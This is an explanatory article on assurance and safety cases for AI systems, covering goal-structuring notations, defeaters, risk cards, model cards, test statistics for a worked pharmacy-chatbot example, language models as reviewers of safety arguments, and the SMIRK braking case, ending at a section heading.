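# Assurance cases for AI safety: how goals, arguments and evidence are tied to risk cards, model cards and test reports

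## What an assurance case is made of

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property, such as security or reliability, in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call the document a safety case. Safety cases are the older kind, and the British nuclear industry was writing them decades before anyone proposed one for a language model.

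*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how people use a safety case. The developer writes it before a major decision, such as whether to release a product. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to whoever makes the decision, such as a board of directors or a regulator.

The most widely quoted definition comes from British defence. It calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for one particular use in one particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), still starts from that wording. The restriction to one use and setting matters in practice because a developer can try to show that a robot is safe at a particular job in a particular building, but nobody can show that it is safe in general.

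An assurance case has to explain why the steps people took and the tests they ran are enough. A checklist or a table of test scores only records those steps and results. The argument must also reach a conclusion about an outcome, which Buhl and colleagues say must be that the system is safe enough. A claim about the product, such as "the design follows the standard", or about the process, such as "we tested it with the best methods", is not sufficient, because a system could satisfy both and still hurt people. The developer has the burden of proof, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

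Checklists can work very well. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) gives the example of DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which set 71 objectives for the most critical software without giving an explicit rationale for them. Yet Rushby knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to software failing its requirements. Such a checklist draws on long experience and works as long as new systems resemble old ones. Once they differ, somebody has to explain afresh why the evidence is sufficient. In *Annexe 5*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, draws a similar contrast for AI between assurance cases, which a team begins at the start of a project, and governance as a "check-box exercise" after the fact.

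### Five parts, for a robot that must stop

Take a robot that carries shelves around a warehouse and must stop for people. A minimal case for that one behaviour has five parts.

The goal is the top-level statement the case must establish, here "The robot stops before it touches any person in the picking aisles." It must be true or false, so "collision safety" would not do. In a larger case, the statements below the goal are called claims. The context defines the goal's terms and where it applies. For this goal, the context is the aisles marked on the site plan, a dry floor and version 4.2 of the control software. The evidence is the test results, analyses, records or field data the author cites. For the robot, it is a report on staged crossings in which technicians pulled a dummy across the robot's path.

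The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the goal. In this example, it is that the crossings covered every kind of aisle and every driving speed, so a robot that stopped for the dummy will stop for a worker. An assumption is a statement the case relies on without supporting it. The dummy wore a high-visibility vest, and the assumption here is that everyone in the aisles wears one too.

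Without the argument, an assurance case is just a claim and a set of test results. A reader might find the results impressive but would have to guess why a dummy in a vest can stand in for a person.

Real cases combine many such fragments. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses the example of an infusion pump that delivers insulin to patients. The goal is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use", and three separate pieces of context define "infusion pump", "adequately safe" and "routine use". The argument then addresses each hazard, meaning a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm. The pump's case has one claim each for blood sugar that falls too low, blood sugar that rises too high, and infection. Under each claim, the author must show that some mitigation, a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe, has dealt with the risk well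 enough. The risk that remains after all the mitigations is the residual risk. "Adequately safe" for the pump means that the developer has reduced the risk from every hazard as low as is reasonably practicable, which does not require eliminating it.

### The robot in GSN and in CAE

For years authors wrote assurance cases as prose, but most now draw them as diagrams. The most common notation is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which a user group maintains through the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The other widely used notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the British firm Adelard.

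| Part | Wording for the robot | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The robot stops before it touches any person in the picking aisles | Rectangle (a "goal") | Claim node |
| Context | Aisles on the site plan, dry floor, software version 4.2 | Rounded box beside the goal | Text inside the claim node |
| Argument | Argument from staged crossings to daily work | Parallelogram (a "strategy") under the goal | Argument node under the claim |
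| Assumption | Everyone in the aisles wears a high-visibility vest | Oval marked "A" beside the strategy | Side-warrant: a condition attached to the argument |
| Extra claim | The robot stopped short of the dummy in every staged crossing | Second rectangle, under the strategy | Optional |
| Evidence | Report on the staged crossings | Circle (a "solution") | Evidence node |

The GSN version needs a sixth box because the standard allows a strategy to rest only on goals, while a goal may rest on another goal, a strategy or a solution. The author therefore has to put a claim between the argument and the test report. This is useful because it makes the author write down what the report establishes. Readers can then see that "the robot stopped for the dummy" is a narrower claim than "the robot stops for any person".

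Other GSN rules have a similar effect. The text in a solution must be a noun phrase, because a test report is not itself a claim. The diagram must not contain loops, so no goal can support itself. An assumption applies to everything below the point where the author attaches it. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument that nobody has developed yet. However, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth.

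The two notations differ less than their users sometimes suggest. Rushby finds that the main differences are the shapes and the direction of the arrows, which run from a goal down to its support in GSN and from the support up to the claim in CAE. CAE users tend to write longer justifications in the argument node, while GSN users rely more on the diagram to convey the meaning. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* and its companion page, *Goal structuring notation*, use the same examples, so "argue by considering safety of subsystems" appears as an argument in CAE and a strategy in GSN. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes a third technique, the claim tree, which is in effect a simplified GSN.

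More worryingly, CAE and GSN both let authors leave out the argument. Adelard treats CAE's separate argument element as optional where the reasoning is straightforward or the audience knows it well, and GSN lets an author connect a goal directly to its sub-goals or evidence. Rushby objects that readers then supply their own reasons, which may not match. In the robot's case, the omission would hide the inference from dummy to worker, which is the weakest point in the case.

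The context box is also ambiguous. Rushby reports that Patrick Graydon found three different readings of it in use. For example, "software version 4.2" could define which robot the goal is about, or it could assert that the robots now in the aisles run version 4.2. Graydon favours treating it as a definition. That seems cleaner, but someone must then check, elsewhere in the case, that the real robots fit the definition.

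### From Windscale to language models

Safety cases grew out of industrial accidents. Britain's nuclear industry began using them for reactor design after the fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, and legislation required them from 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing methods. Two years later an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167, and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases for the offshore industry.

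According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75% within a decade. That is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the drop was due to safety cases rather than other changes on the platforms. Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 showed that some safety cases are bad.

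Defence and rail also adopted the method. The ICO lists the Ministry of Defence's standards 00-55 and 00-56 and the railway safety regulations of 2006 among the British rules on such cases.

Early safety cases were narratives about a design, and many contained no explicit argument. That changed in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American type of reactor that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown. Engineers had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they began to require an argument explaining how the evidence met the goals. These arguments were still hard to find in the prose, and Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, who studied industrial safety cases, complained in 1995 that "the onus on discovering the argument was on the reader". Kelly and McDermid worked at the University of York, where Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) had originated in the early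 1990s. Kelly developed it further in his 1998 doctoral thesis.

The developers of both notations drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who argued in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that formal logic describes everyday reasoning poorly. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) adapts one of his examples. The claim is that Harry is a British citizen, and the data are that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant linking them is that people born in Bermuda are British citizens. The backing for the warrant is the nationality law. A qualifier such as "presumably" marks how firmly the speaker holds the claim, and a rebuttal gives the exceptions, such as both parents being foreigners not legally settled there.

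Claim, data and warrant became the claim, evidence and argument of an assurance case. The qualifier mostly dropped out. Most cases would have a more honest top-level claim if they kept it, as in "The robot will presumably stop."

The use of assurance cases for frontier AI is recent. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues reported interest from academics, the British government, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but also a lack of clarity about what a case for such a system would look like. Their sketch uses an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it lacks the capability needed to cause the harm. They set an example goal (less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths) and break it down into capabilities the model must not have. They do not claim that such a case would be sufficient. Evidence for it is hard to collect because testers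 cannot let a model help with a real attack, so they use a proxy task, which stands in for the harmful activity.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence available for AI systems into several categories, including behavioural tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), benchmark comparisons, logs from real operation, and studies of the mechanisms inside a model.

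### Support without proof

True premises guarantee the conclusion of a deductive argument, but they only make the conclusion of an inductive argument likely. For example, if all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates must be mortal. Rushby takes an inductive example from Toulmin, in which hardly any Swedes are Roman Catholics and Peterson is a Swede, so Peterson is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic.

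Assurance cases are mostly of this inductive kind, because the evidence is always a sample. Testers cannot run every path through a program of even moderate size or stage every way a tired worker might wander into an aisle. Each successful crossing gives some reason to believe the goal is met, but however many succeed, an untested one could still fail.

Logicians can check a deductive argument step by step, but there is no generally accepted way to measure how strong an inductive one is. Rushby proposed confining the uncertainty to the lowest claims in the case. Reviewers would weigh the evidence for each one and, if it passed a threshold, treat the claim as settled. Every step above would then have to be strictly deductive. For the robot, the author could no longer go straight from tests with a dummy to a claim about workers. The case would also have to claim that the staged crossings included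 every condition that affects whether the robot detects a person, and give evidence for that. Rushby called the proposal radical and was unsure it was feasible, but it would at least make that claim explicit, even if nobody could support it.

Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence in a claim by listing the reasons to doubt it and counting how many the evidence has removed. In their example, a program has four blocks of code, and a single test runs three of them without failure. Confidence that no block contains a glaring error is then "3/4", which means that three of the four doubts have been removed, not that the claim has a 75% probability of being true. 2/4 is also different from 1/2, because the number of doubts on the list is itself information. A weakness of this method is that a trivial doubt counts as much as a serious one. The list is also never complete, as they acknowledge.

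### How a defeater attacks

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording defeaters and gives the example of a small drone. The claim is that the drone can fly safely in current wind conditions, and the defeater is unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. Goodenough and colleagues write the general pattern as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S, T and so on are the defeaters. They distinguish three kinds of defeater by what each one casts doubt on.

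A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself. If Harry renounced British citizenship, he is not British, wherever he was born. For the robot, a rebutting defeater would be an accident log entry showing that it ran over a worker's foot in a picking aisle last March. The goal would then be false, no matter how good the staged crossings were.

An undermining defeater challenges the evidence. If Harry was in fact born in London, the premise is wrong, though he may still be British. Goodenough and colleagues name two defeaters of this kind for test results that come up in almost any review: the method for deciding whether a test passed was faulty, or the results came from a different version of the system. For example, the contact sensor on the dummy may have been unplugged, or the trials may have used version 4.1.

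An undercutting defeater breaks the step from evidence to claim without casting doubt on the evidence itself. Harry was born in Bermuda, but to two foreign parents who were not settled there, so his birthplace is no longer enough to establish his nationality. Similarly, suppose the test dummy always stood upright, but workers often crouch to reach the bottom shelf. The test report is still accurate, and the robot may stop for crouching people, but nobody has a reason to think it does.

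The terms vary between sources. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for a method of building and reviewing these cases, lists only two kinds of defeat and uses "undercutting" for evidence too weak to justify the confidence required. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes GSN's notation for adding challenges to a diagram, which also has two kinds, rebuttal and undercutting. The threefold division is worth keeping because each kind needs a different repair. A faulty test needs to be rerun, a broken step needs a new argument or a different test, and a false claim requires a change to the robot.

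Faulty reasoning steps are probably the easiest flaws to miss. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters into seven broad categories. One is logical fallacies, which mainly damage the argument and are hard to identify. Rushby cites a study by Greenwell and colleagues of three published assurance cases. All three contained fallacious reasoning, and different reviewers found different errors, so review by one careful reader offers limited protection.

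*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the *Assurance 2.0* method, under which the team must either refute each defeater raised or openly accept it as residual doubt. Until the team has done so for every defeater, the case is incomplete and its top-level claim has no support.

### The records a case draws on

A case seldom contains its raw material. It points to other documents, and three kinds matter most for AI systems.

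A risk card is a short, structured record of one risk. It covers who the system may harm, how, and in which use, along with what people know about the risk so far. One card for the warehouse might describe the robot hitting a picker from behind while the picker crouches at a low shelf.

A model card is a developer's summary of a model's intended uses, test results and limits, and a system card covers the deployed system. Gohar and colleagues, who based their own form partly on model cards, describe them as documenting the limitations and risks of AI models. This documentation is useful material for an assurance case, but it is not an argument that the risks are acceptable.

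A test report covers one test and records the version tested, the method, the sample, the results and their uncertainty. The evidence node at the bottom of an assurance case usually points to a test report, so a reviewer who wants to know whether the robot was ever tested with a crouching dummy has to look there.

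## Following one risk from its risk card to the test report

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website, and customers send it 10,000 questions a day. Most are about deliveries and opening hours, but 1 in 50 are about how much of a medicine to take, and the chatbot might answer with a dangerous dose. An assurance case has to trace that risk through several records, which different people write at different times. Even if every record is accurate, the case can fail because two of them describe different things.

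### The risk card

The pharmacy's safety team starts with a risk card. Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues proposed the format in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) because they found existing documents either too broad or too narrow for judging one product. A taxonomy of harms is meant to cover every language model, while a model card covers only one, even though many models share the same risks. A risk card describes a risk without tying it to any model, so that anyone can reuse it.

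They count both the probability of a harm and its impact as part of the risk. Under their headings, the pharmacy's card might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Dangerous dose |
| Description | The chatbot recommends more of a medicine than is safe for the person who will take it |
| Category | Material harm from poor information, for example in medicine |
| Who suffers which harm | Customer or child: physical. Pharmacy: legal |
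| Evidence of harm | Poison-centre records of accidental overdoses |
| What has to happen first | The customer believes the answer and takes or gives the dose |
| Sample | A parent asks about paracetamol for a child of 12 kg and gets the adult dose |

The card justifies addressing this risk in the case, because the format requires either a credible citation or a clear scenario in which someone gets hurt. It also states what has to happen before harm occurs, which suggests where a mitigation could help. For example, the pharmacy could stop the wrong dose from reaching customers or make them less likely to act on it.

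However, the card has no field for how often the chatbot fails or for mitigations. The sample isn't evidence about the pharmacy's chatbot either. Derczynski and colleagues used several models to produce the samples for their starter set and deliberately left out which model wrote which. They explain that the samples are "only ever illustrative" because models change so quickly.

They recommend that people with the right expertise probe a particular chatbot by hand to find out how it behaves, recording how many attempts they make and which ones work. They distrust automated scoring, partly because detectors go out of date. Some detectors flagged every message containing "toot" as profane, which became a problem on Mastodon, a social network where a toot is a post. Probing by hand is a good way to discover failures, but testers who hunt for weak spots aren't sampling the questions that customers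 ask, so their success rate can't show how often customers will get a dangerous answer.

### From the card to a claim

"Dangerous dose" can't be true or false, so the team must restate it as a claim: "The chatbot gives a dangerous answer to at most 1 in 1,000 dosage questions from customers." The context defines the terms. The chatbot is version 3.2 with its dose filter on. A dosage question is any question about how much of a medicine to take or how often, and an answer is dangerous if a pharmacist judges that following it would take the person over the safe maximum.

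The pharmacy would also have to justify the limit elsewhere in the case. The chatbot gets 200 dosage questions a day, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 would allow a dangerous answer every five days. The pharmacy could argue that this is tolerable because most customers also read the packet. It could instead claim that the chatbot is no worse than its telephone staff, but then it would need to know how often the staff get doses wrong. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, which reviews 112 studies, reports that AI safety cases frequently make such comparisons without establishing how safe the baseline is.

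The mitigation is the dose filter. Before a customer sees an answer, the filter finds any dose in it and looks up the maximum in the pharmacy's dosage table. If the dose is above that maximum, the filter replaces it with the maximum.

AI developers often layer safeguards like this so that one can catch what another misses. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *International AI Safety Report* that there are still important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world. The pharmacy has to test the model and the filter together, because multiplying their separate error rates could understate the risk. Suppose the model alone gives a dangerous dose once in 100 dosage questions, and the filter misses one overdose in 10. The combined rate would be 1 in 1,000 only if the filter's miss rate applies to the particular mistakes this model makes. A parent who gives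 a child's weight in pounds might confuse both the model and the filter. If the filter missed half of the model's overdoses, the combined rate would be 1 in 200.

### Three thousand clean answers

To decide how many questions to ask, the testers can calculate the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers if every answer in the test is safe. Let *p* be the true rate, and suppose the testers draw *n* questions independently and at random from those that customers send. The chance that all *n* answers are safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%. At any higher rate, all *n* answers would be safe less than 5% of the time.

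Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To bring the bound down to the limit of 1 in 1,000, the testers need about 3,000 questions (2,995 exactly) with no dangerous answers. A test of 100 questions with no dangerous answers only rules out rates above about 3%, which is 30 times the limit.

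Now suppose that two of the 3,000 answers are dangerous. The observed rate of 0.067% is below the 0.1% limit, but that isn't enough for a pass, because a chatbot with a true rate well above the limit could easily produce only two failures in a sample this size. The upper bound is now the rate at which two or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time. That is about 6.3/*n*, or 0.21%, so the claim fails.

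If the chatbot fails the test, the evidence doesn't support the claim, but the claim may still be true. A chatbot that gives one dangerous answer in 10,000 is ten times better than it needs to be, yet it has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 questions. This risk comes from putting the burden of proof on the developer. The pharmacy can reduce it by planning a larger test in advance. With 6,300 questions, the chatbot could fail twice and still pass the test. But the pharmacy can't keep adding questions until the bound falls below the limit, because that gives a bad chatbot many chances to pass.

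If the team instead repairs the chatbot, it needs 3,000 fresh questions to test the new version. The team used the old questions to find and fix errors, so results on them are now weak evidence of how the chatbot handles questions the team hasn't seen.

The rule of three also depends on conditions that are easy to miss in a test report. One is that the trials are independent. If the testers wrote 300 questions and rephrased each one ten times, the ten versions of a question will probably all get safe answers or all get dangerous ones. In the worst case, the test counts as only 300 trials, and the bound is 1%. Another condition is that the graders notice every dangerous answer. If they catch only 80% of them, finding none in 3,000 questions gives a bound of about 0.125%, which is too high.

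At two minutes an answer, grading would take a pharmacist about 100 hours. That is a real expense for a pharmacy chain, but it seems reasonable for a product that will answer 73,000 dosage questions a year.

### The model card entry

Next, the pharmacy publishes the result in its model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced these cards after people discovered, often only once the systems were in use, that several commercial systems worked badly for some groups. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems couldn't detect her face. Buyers had no standard document where they could check for such problems.

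Their model card is one or two pages long and has nine sections: model details (including the version), intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The intended-use section also lists out-of-scope uses. The results should include separate figures for different groups and conditions, with confidence intervals where possible. Developers now also publish model cards for their most capable models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

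The pharmacy's entry could read "Dosage questions, version 3.2, filter on: 0 dangerous answers in 3,000 (95% upper bound 0.1%)." This makes the result easy to find, but the evidence is still in the test report. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it, and they doubt that any standard format could prevent misleading cards. They also intend a card to accompany a model only after a careful review has found that the foreseeable benefits outweigh the risks. An assurance case is one way of doing that review, so a case that cited the card's existence as evidence of safety would be circular.

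A reviewer may also want to know the circumstances of the test. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for reporting the context of an evaluation, to complement model cards and system cards, because audit reports are currently incomplete and inconsistent. For the pharmacy, it would matter whether the chatbot's developers chose the questions. An audit card could help a reviewer decide how far to trust the test report, but it can't make up for a test that was too small.

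To keep track of all this, the team gives each record an identifier and lists the links in a table:

| Record | Content | Links to |
|---|---|---|
| Risk card R7 | Dangerous dose | C7 |
| Claim C7 | At most 1 dangerous answer in 1,000 dosage questions; version 3.2, filter on | R7, M7, T7 |
| Mitigation M7 | Dose filter, which corrects any dose above the table's maximum | C7, T7 |
| Test report T7 | Version 3.2, filter on; 2,700 questions in English and 300 in Spanish; 0 dangerous answers; bound 0.1% | C7, M7 |
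| Model card entry | 0 dangerous answers in 3,000 dosage questions; bound 0.1% | T7 |

A reader should be able to start at any row and reach the others. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) describes a similar need for medical devices, where safety documents must link to requirements, design elements, risk controls, test evidence and decisions about residual risk. Some safety rules require a hazard log, which has much the same purpose.

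These links are often missing in AI safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* found that many kinds of case don't specify how recent the evidence is, how much it covers or how it connects to the claims. At most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring after release. This gap is serious for a chatbot because its developer can replace the model at any time.

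### Breaking the links

Suppose the testers used version 3.1, and the pharmacy released 3.2 the following week. The test report is accurate, but only for the older version. Mitchell and colleagues show how much versions can differ, using a Google tool that scores comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 treated the terms much more evenly. An update can also make software worse, so the pharmacy would have to repeat the test or argue that the update can't affect doses. That argument is plausible if the update only moved a button, but much less so if it replaced the model.

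A mismatch in language is harder to spot, because an English report on English questions may never mention language. Suppose a tenth of the pharmacy's customers write in Spanish, but the testers asked all 3,000 questions in English. An error rate above 1% in Spanish would break the claim, even if the chatbot made no mistakes in English. The sample in the table avoids this problem by including Spanish questions in proportion. However, its 300 Spanish questions only give a bound of 1% on the error rate in Spanish, so Spanish speakers might still face ten times the risk that the claim allows on average. To promise every customer the same level of safety, the pharmacy needs 3,000 clean answers in each language.

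Perhaps the testers bypassed the filter by connecting directly to the model, and still saw no dangerous answers. The model then passed without help, but the test gives no support to the claim that the filter works. It also couldn't have revealed the errors that the filter can introduce when it rewrites answers. For example, if the filter misread 5 ml of a child's syrup as 5 grams, it would replace a safe dose with an adult one. If the model had failed the test, the pharmacy still wouldn't know how many of the overdoses the filter would have caught.

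The last link can fail even when the test is perfect. The model card might give only an overall figure, such as "99.6% of answers acceptable, based on 50,000 customer questions." At 1 question in 50, only 1,000 of those would be about dosage. The chatbot could have given a dangerous answer to 200 of them, a rate of 20%, and still have reached 99.6% overall. This is why Mitchell and colleagues want separate results for each group. In their example of a model that detects smiles in photographs, the share of detected smiles that weren't smiles was much higher for older men than for other groups, which the average alone would not have shown.

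### Risks without a card

If nobody writes a risk down, nobody makes a claim about it or tests for it. Derczynski and colleagues advise that a risk may not need a card without clear evidence of harm. This keeps the collection of cards credible, but it leaves out risks that haven't yet caused harm.

In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) try to automate the search for relevant risks. Their software combines a description of an application with a risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which has 24 categories, to form a sentence such as "this risk is a risk in this application". A language model splits the sentence into smaller claims, a web search collects passages about each one, and a probabilistic model estimates whether the passages support it. If more than half of the smaller claims have support, the software counts the risk as relevant and lists the sources on a risk card.

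To test LITMUS, the team used 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database. A language model rewrote each one as a neutral description of the application, as if nothing had happened yet. ChatGPT generated another 120 pairs, each matching an application with a risk meant to be irrelevant to it. LITMUS identified 196 of the 200 real risks, but it also found support for 33 of the 120 irrelevant ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real risks it found with the share of its positive results that were correct, was 0.91.

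GPT-OSS-120B, a language model without this machinery, scored 0.92 on the same pairs. Their results diverged when the team reversed the wording to "is not a risk". GPT-OSS-120B then raised 55 false alarms and LITMUS raised 11, although LITMUS also missed 23 real risks. The team concludes that GPT-OSS-120B is biased towards reporting a risk in any application.

They also checked 75 of the citations that GPT-OSS-120B gave for its answers. Only a third had the title of a real paper, and only 18.7% had the author, year, venue and link all correct. LITMUS takes its links from search results, so it doesn't invent sources in this way, but the sources may still be irrelevant. Three experts examined 50 of its records and had a majority view on relevance for 47. LITMUS's judgement that the passage was relevant matched that view in 38 of them. The experts agreed with each other on relevance only about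 two-thirds of the time.

One of the published example cards suggests how loosely a risk can be tied to its supporting evidence. It lists exposure to toxic content as a risk for software that manages a fleet of vehicles, with a probability of 0.98. The supporting passage states only that training data from public websites is likely to contain toxic content, which would apply to almost any language model.

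LITMUS treats a lack of literature as a lack of support, so a new hazard looks the same as an irrelevant one. It also failed on a house-price model based on Zillow, a property company that closed its home-buying business after inaccurate price predictions. The search found papers on highly accurate price models, and LITMUS counted them as evidence against the risk.

For the pharmacy, such a card could show that somebody looked for risks, and where. It couldn't support a limit of 1 in 1,000, because LITMUS doesn't estimate how likely or how severe a harm is. Its makers recommend using it for documented risks, alongside experts who try to anticipate undocumented ones.

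### Recording the doubts

Even if all the pharmacy's links hold, a pharmacist reviewing the case might point out that a customer with a cold may already be taking a remedy that contains paracetamol. The filter checks one medicine at a time, and the graders saw only what customers typed, so an answer could pass the test and still lead someone to exceed the safe maximum dose.

This is a defeater, and the team needs a place to record it. Gohar and colleagues developed Defeater Cards because they found that teams record defeaters inconsistently and often lose the reasoning behind them. They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for good documentation, such as linking each defeater to the version of the system in which it came up. They organised the card around six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how.

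On the pharmacy's card, "what" would be claim C7 and the source of the doubt, the pharmacist's review. "Why" would be the hidden assumption that customers mention everything they are taking, and how serious it would be if they don't. "Who" would be the reviewer's expertise as a pharmacist rather than a name. "When" might be the winter cold season, and "where" would be the filter and any question about a common painkiller. Under "how", the team might write that the chatbot will now ask about other medicines before giving a dose. The residual risk is that some customers will answer wrongly.

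The card is useful because it holds detail that an ordinary box on a diagram has little room for. This is clearest in the drone example that Gohar and colleagues fill in. The drone combines several sensors to detect other aircraft, and the safety argument rests on the assumption that this makes detection more reliable. Gohar and colleagues note on the card that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors, and that the proposed fix isn't available on all airframes.

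Even so, a card doesn't guarantee that the links are right. In the drone example, the challenged claim is G1.2 in the introductory text but C3.2 on the card, with slightly different wording. This mismatch is trivial in a published illustration, but in a real case with hundreds of nodes it could send a reviewer to the wrong claim.

Gohar and colleagues applied the format to two cases, the drone and a molecular program made of DNA, and released twelve more cards for seven systems. They leave user studies to future work, so nobody has shown that the cards help reviewers find or fix more problems. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills its cards with minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones. For example, the pharmacy could easily write twenty cards about spelling mistakes and none about cold remedies.

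### Language models as critics

People usually look for defeaters by going through the argument element by element, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends. This takes time, and engineers may overlook flaws in their own designs, so several groups have used language models to do some of the work.

In one of the larger trials, reported in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), a University of Toronto team and its partners had GPT-4 generate 171 defeaters for two existing cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. About 52% of the defeaters were concrete about what was wrong, where and why, and only about 5% could not be repaired. Eight practitioners also tried the tool and added about 32% of its suggestions to their cases. People and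 the model each found defeaters the other had missed.

Viger argues that this is a relatively safe use of language models, because a mistaken defeater creates false doubt instead of false confidence. That seems right for each defeater alone, but a team with a long list of plausible doubts could wrongly conclude that it has covered everything and miss a defeater that matters.

It is also unclear what counts as a good defeater. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed two reviewers' scores for the Toronto set using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In the cruise-control case, kappa was 0.44 for where the problem lay, the highest value found, and −0.02 for why it mattered, which is no better than chance.

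Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier to score the defeaters automatically and report an average F1 score of 0.84. That figure makes the classifier look more useful than it is. They tested it mainly on defeaters that the reviewers had disagreed about, and gave credit for matching either reviewer. Their main model gave the top mark to 169 of the 184 items it scored for "what" and "why", while one reviewer gave it to 102 and the other to 125. A classifier that gives nearly everything the top mark will often match the more generous reviewer, but it is little help in deciding which defeaters to read.

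The most sceptical assessment comes from two NASA researchers, Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. They found 14 works on using language models for assurance cases. Eight tested whether the idea worked, and Graydon and Lehman concluded that none had shown that it did. Many of the tests checked whether a model could reproduce published defeaters, which it might have seen during training, and the examples were much smaller than real safety cases. Graydon and Lehman also ask whether a checklist of common defeaters would help people just as much. They worry more that engineers who supervise a model may do less of the thinking themselves, and nobody has measured how well people supervise one.

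Reviewing a whole case is harder than suggesting doubts about parts of it. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues) turned standard review criteria into formal rules and gave them to four models. DeepSeek-R1 did best, ahead of GPT-4.1, but the models sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to be useful, and the paper concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. None of these trials used a model from 2026. Current models are much more capable and would probably do better, but the concern about the people supervising them would remain.

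A rule-based program may be better than a language model at finding some faults. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) compares the two at checking research claims against recorded evidence that contained 553 deliberate faults. The program found all of them, a language model found 61.8%, and a language model with access to a calculator found 57.7%. The faults were of a kind that suits fixed rules, so the result doesn't carry over to assurance arguments in general, but several of the pharmacy's broken links are of that kind too. A short script could compare the version, language and filter setting in the test report with those in the claim every time the chatbot changes, though it could not have identified the cold remedy case.

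## A complete case for a pedestrian detector: SMIRK

Developers seldom publish a real safety case together with its evidence, so outsiders can rarely check the links in one. An early exception is the case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the argument, the test results, the source code and 185 GB of images. They believed theirs was the first fully open safety case for a machine-learning component in a driver-assistance system.

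The simulated car has a radar and a camera. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5, an off-the-shelf neural network that the team trained to draw a box around any pedestrian. A second network checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images, and a few simple rules reject impossible detections, such as pedestrians in mid-air. If a detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes at full force. The safety case covers this recognition component but not the radar or the brakes.

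The team deliberately kept the operating conditions simple. The car drives on a single-lane country road at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stays upright and moves in one direction at a constant speed. The developer of a general-purpose model couldn't write such a description, because nobody can list the model's uses in advance. Even for these narrow conditions, the case needed 34 documents, data sets and other records.

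### AMLAS, stage by stage

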